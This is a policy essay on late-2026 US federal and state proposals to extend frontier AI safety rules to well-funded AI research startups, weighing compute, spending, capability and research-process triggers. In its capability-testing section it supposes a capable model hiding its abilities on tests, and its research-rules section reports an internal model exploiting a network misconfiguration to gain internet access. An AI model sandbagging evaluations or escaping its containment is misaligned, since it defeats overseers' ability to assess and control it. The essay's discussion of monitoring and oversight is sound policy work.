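A startup tempted to take people out of its research loop could benefit from an outside check. Several proposals from 2026 would extend safety rules to more companies. Some would lower the compute threshold, while others would base coverage on a company's spending, its models' capabilities or how it does research. Most of these proposals would change less for Example Labs than their supporters or critics suggest.

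### Anthropic's proposal of 10^25 FLOP

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, mainly as advice to the US federal government. The framework proposes a law that would cover only developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of California's threshold. To be covered, a developer would also have to either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

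A company without revenue can meet the spending condition, but it would have to spend $1 billion a year. Example Labs has raised only $650 million in total, so it could pass 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of about $19 million, without being covered. To meet the condition, Discovery Loop and Mirendil would each have to spend, in a single year, more than 80% of the money they have raised. None of the startups publishes its spending, but on these figures the framework probably wouldn't cover any of them yet.

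A covered developer would have to publish and follow a safety policy, certify its compliance every year and report critical incidents within 15 days. It would also have to give an independent evaluator access to its most capable models. Every six months it would have to publish a risk report on the models it offers to others and "any substantially riskier models the developer deploys internally". A laboratory that offers no models to others has nothing to compare its internal models with, but the clause would presumably still cover any that posed a serious risk.

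The penalties would do little to deter such a laboratory. Fines would scale with global annual revenue, so a startup that spent $1 billion a year and sold nothing might pay very little. Another remedy is a ban on deploying further models, which wouldn't deter a company with no plans to deploy any. Congress could fix the first problem by basing fines on spending.

On October 16, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft classifies models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). The bill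 therefore probably kept the framework's conditions on revenue and spending.

### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise President Trump on AI, wrote in October that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Amodei had again asked Congress for legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that the rules would burden smaller firms and independent developers, while richer laboratories could absorb the cost and gain an advantage. The article puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's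 proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

Sacks has a point about the compute threshold on its own. A startup with $50 million can already afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and the cost keeps falling. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most startups rent their models and never pretrain one.

The objection is much weaker if the bill kept the framework's size conditions, because a startup with $50 million can't spend $1 billion a year on research. The word "eventually" is fair, though, since one or two more funding rounds like Mirendil's latest could take a startup's spending above that threshold.

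Anthropic's disclosure on December 4 also makes the hundredfold gap look smaller. The gap is less than tenfold for the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

The closest thing to a reply from Anthropic came in the summer, before the bill leaked. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state governments, told WIRED, "It's hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold." The magazine countered that Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral, which have each raised billions of dollars, could meet it. It suggested a better defense, that any company large enough to build a powerful model should follow the same rules because the risks are the same.

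That is a good answer to Sacks, but it is awkward for Anthropic's own proposal. If the risk comes from the model, the requirement to test it shouldn't depend on the company's revenue. Cimino didn't settle the matter in October, when the statement mainly responded to people who found the bill too weak.

### The safety advocates' criticism

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The court would also have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

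Independent evaluators would check the developers, but the evaluators could certify themselves and accept payment from the developers. The lawyer Charlie Bullock predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, though the bar for using it shouldn't be so high that nobody does. He added that the harm thresholds came from California law. Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterward, because some AI accidents can't be undone. The draft covers a model's use as well as its release, so an order might apply to a laboratory that releases nothing, but only if Commerce knew that the model existed.

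The most important criticism for startups is that the draft would preempt, or override, state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI. Suppose Example Labs has trained a model large enough to make it a frontier developer under California's SB 53, and so must report critical safety incidents. If the federal law overrode SB 53 and also exempted Example Labs because of its size, that duty would disappear without a federal replacement.

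A bill meant to extend safety rules could therefore leave a rich startup with fewer duties than it has now. Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised a revision. Congress could avoid the problem by leaving state laws in force for any developer the federal law doesn't cover.

Hashim also liked parts of the draft, including its security provisions and its treatment of automated AI research and containment failures. These parts would help only at the companies the bill covers.

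### Counting research spending

Anthropic's framework has a compute threshold alongside a threshold for revenue or spending. A law could drop the compute threshold and cover developers based only on characteristics of the company. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) recommends this approach, with yearly spending on AI research or computing as a possible trigger. It also says that the rules should often focus on a developer's procedures and activities. A spending trigger suits automated research because even small experiments appear in a company's accounts.

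Whether the startups would be covered then depends on the amount. This table shows what they would spend each year if they spent all their funding on research at an even rate.

| Total funding | Over three years | Over two years | In one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $650 million (Recursive, Example Labs) | $217 million | $325 million | $650 million |
| $1.2 billion (Discovery Loop, Mirendil) | $400 million | $600 million | $1.2 billion |

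A threshold of $100 million a year would cover all of these companies at any of these rates. A threshold of $1 billion would cover only Discovery Loop and Mirendil, and only if they spent nearly everything within a year. Unlike the $100 million test in New York's original RAISE Act, such a threshold would count small experiments as well as frontier model training.

The main difficulty is deciding which spending counts. A carmaker could spend $100 million a year on software for self-driving cars, and few people want frontier safety rules for that. The policy writer Dean Ball has drafted a model statute that defines "frontier AI research and development" by what an activity is intended to develop. Intent is often hard to prove, but the startups in this field tell investors what they intend to develop.

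Ball's draft also treats anyone who substantially modifies an existing model as the developer of the result. That would remove SB 53's uncertainty about startups that continue training someone else's open model.

A cloud company that invests in a startup may supply it with chips at a discount, so the rule would have to count them at market price. Measuring spending over the previous calendar year, as SB 53 does with revenue, could also delay coverage. Discovery Loop's first full year of spending would be 2027, so its duties might not begin until January 2028. A running total for the past 12 months would cover a fast-growing company sooner.

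No reasonable spending threshold would catch a cheap laboratory that discovered something as important as the transformer.

### Testing what a model can do

Regulators mostly care about what a model can do, which compute and spending indicate only roughly. OpenAI's proposals come closer to using capability as the trigger. On June 2, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law, which Khan (2026) examines in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the blueprint calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate "the most capable frontier models". Evaluation would be mandatory, but CAISI could not approve or block a release.

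"Most capable" is a relative standard, so a startup whose model is six months behind the leaders might never meet it. Yet that model might have the same hacking abilities that alarmed the US government when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Defenses may have improved by then, but probably not everywhere. A fixed standard, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network unaided, would cover the startup regardless of what the leaders were doing, and it would also cover more companies every year.

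Anthropic's framework suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models come to need less computation. The problem with such a threshold is that someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it.

A law could avoid this problem by testing in stages. It could require a cheap automatic test of hacking and research skills for every model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $1.9 million. Only models with high scores would need a full evaluation. Example Labs' small experiments would fall below the threshold, but a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would need the test. Magic's safety policy worked in much the same way.

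Companies would have some reason to run the first test badly. A developer that wanted a low score could give the model few attempts or poor tools, and a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities. The tests would also have to be replaced often as models improved. A developer wouldn't know its duties until it had paid for the training.

The rule would also have to cover systems, not only models, or it would miss a startup whose software makes a rented Claude model much better at research.

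### Rules for the research itself

In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue that rules for releases could not have prevented the accidents of summer 2026, because those accidents happened during research and testing with unreleased models. They cite an Axios report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. They want policymakers to oversee the creation of science-based protocols for AI research.

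MacCarthy and Beier describe the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that slows down alone may suffer a permanent loss. A law can change that if it covers every serious competitor. If it exempts a startup with $1.2 billion, the large companies can still point to a competitor that doesn't have to slow down.

The proposal most closely aimed at automated research would require a laboratory to evaluate an internal model before using it to build a successor. Dave Kasten, a policy specialist quoted in Transformer, observed that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. If the laboratory had to report the evaluation's result, a regulator could learn about such a model earlier.

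The rule would cover Example Labs whatever its revenue, but both a broad and a narrow reading of "successor" cause problems. If each of the roughly 290 changes that Example Labs might keep produced a successor, and each evaluation took two weeks, evaluating them one after another would take about 11 years. If only a complete new pretraining run counted, the agents could improve for years without any evaluation.

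A ban on recursive self-improvement could apply to a student with a rented chip if it defined the term broadly, as AI systems that improve AI systems. A narrow definition, limited to systems that need no human help at all, would let a company avoid the ban by having one person approve each new project.

It may be better to avoid the term and apply a rule when a company's agents are permitted to start training runs and change the training code without a person approving each step. The company would evaluate the agents before granting those permissions, and again every few months or after a large jump in their scores. If the rule applied only to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on research, it would cover Example Labs but not the student.

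Lorica discusses a proposal to require three to nine months of public deployment before a company can use a model for internal research. He is unconvinced, because public use may not reveal the risks of giving a model access to research tools and training systems. The rule would be even stranger for Example Labs, which would have to release a model it never intended to release.

Security rules avoid most of these problems. In September, an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused some training while it improved its safeguards. Lorica would support requiring laboratories to monitor their agents for unauthorized activity and report serious incidents involving internal models. A regulator could enforce these rules without deciding whether the research was recursive.

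### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought Congress shouldn't pass it as written.

The draft would require frontier developers to publish safety policies, document their models and report critical incidents. Developers would also have to hire auditors licensed by CAISI, which would get $100 million a year and become a regulator. The auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate, which the Illinois audit doesn't do. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the published documents. Bullock thinks this would be a real improvement on California's law, under which xAI can comply with a minimal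 policy.

The draft let CAISI penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but it didn't clearly require the developer to follow the auditor's advice. A Trahan aide told Transformer that the final bill would require developers to do so. The draft also protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, so an engineer who reported a dangerous but legal experiment would not be protected.

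Parts of the transparency section come almost word for word from SB 53. If Congress also adopted SB 53's definitions, most of the duties would not apply to Example Labs because it has no revenue.

The draft could still have affected Example Labs by preempting state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model for three years. It defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and safety evaluation, which covers all the work of a laboratory that deploys nothing. Even if California's yearly review had recommended covering well-funded startups, the legislature probably couldn't have acted on the recommendation until the preemption ended.

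### Federal bills in December 2026

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version of their draft in July as the FRONTIER Act. In November, Trahan released a revision that sets a minimum standard and adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The revision improves the content of the rules, but a bill can require covered companies to assess automated research without extending coverage to more of the companies that do it. Anthropic's framework has the same limitation.

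In the week of December 4, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy also published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), both bills, like the revised FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a startup would at least keep the state duties it has now.

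Schiff's bill would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a laboratory that releases nothing would not need to apply.

Semafor reported in September that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were working on a fourth bill, which it described as the only viable option before 2027. Cruz said the bill would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which suggests that automated research was not his main concern.

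None of these bills had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

States may move faster. In November, California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories. A Massachusetts proposal would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. CSIS notes that elements shared by state bills are already inspiring federal proposals. Congress may therefore copy the states' exemptions for small companies as well as the duties they impose.

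### The case for exempting small firms

Compliance has fixed costs, so the same rule could barely affect Anthropic, the market leader, and still shut down its smallest competitors. Suppose a company needs ten specialists, at $500,000 a year each, to write risk reports, run tests and deal with evaluators. The $5 million annual cost would ruin a startup with $10 million, while Anthropic spends nearly 2,000 times that cost on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter.

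Europe's experience with data protection supports this concern. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found that the EU's privacy law led about a third of the apps on Google's Play store to leave, and that new app releases fell by half. Legislators tend to underestimate this kind of loss because nobody can list the products that were never made.

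Competition matters especially in AI, where a few companies may gain enormous power. New entrants can offer cheaper models, try methods that the leaders have neglected and hire researchers who disagree with them. Anthropic drafted the bill that Sacks attacked, and people are right to scrutinize rules that a market leader writes for its own industry. Even Anthropic supported the exemption for startups in SB 53 when it endorsed that bill, though it also argued that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

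Defenders of an exemption can also point out that nobody has reported a serious accident at one of these startups. Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He would rely on product liability instead of an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under liability, a company pays for the harm it causes but chooses its own precautions, so a careful startup avoids paperwork designed for a company the size of Google.

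This argument is strong for a startup with $10 million but much weaker for Discovery Loop, which has $1.2 billion and 43 employees. The same $5 million a year would be about 0.4% of its funding, which would hardly have put off investors in an oversubscribed round. Finding the ten specialists would be harder than paying them, because they would increase the staff by almost a quarter.

The competition argument is stronger. Detailed rules modeled on Anthropic's procedures could force a startup to copy an organization with thousands of employees, and sending research plans to evaluators might expose the startup's best ideas. These are reasons to write shorter rules and protect secrets, but not to exempt a company with 43 employees and a billion dollars from reporting a serious accident.

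The lack of known accidents is evidence of low risk, but it would be more convincing if the startups had to report accidents. This is a reason to begin by requiring incident reports, basic security and whistleblower protection, and to leave licensing until there is more evidence of harm.

Liability would probably work worst for these laboratories. Example Labs sells no product, so a victim would have to bring a claim other than product liability, such as negligence. If its agents did $5 billion of damage, victims could recover only what the company still had, at most $650 million plus any insurance. Lorica doubts that insurers could price such a risk, because they have little historical data.
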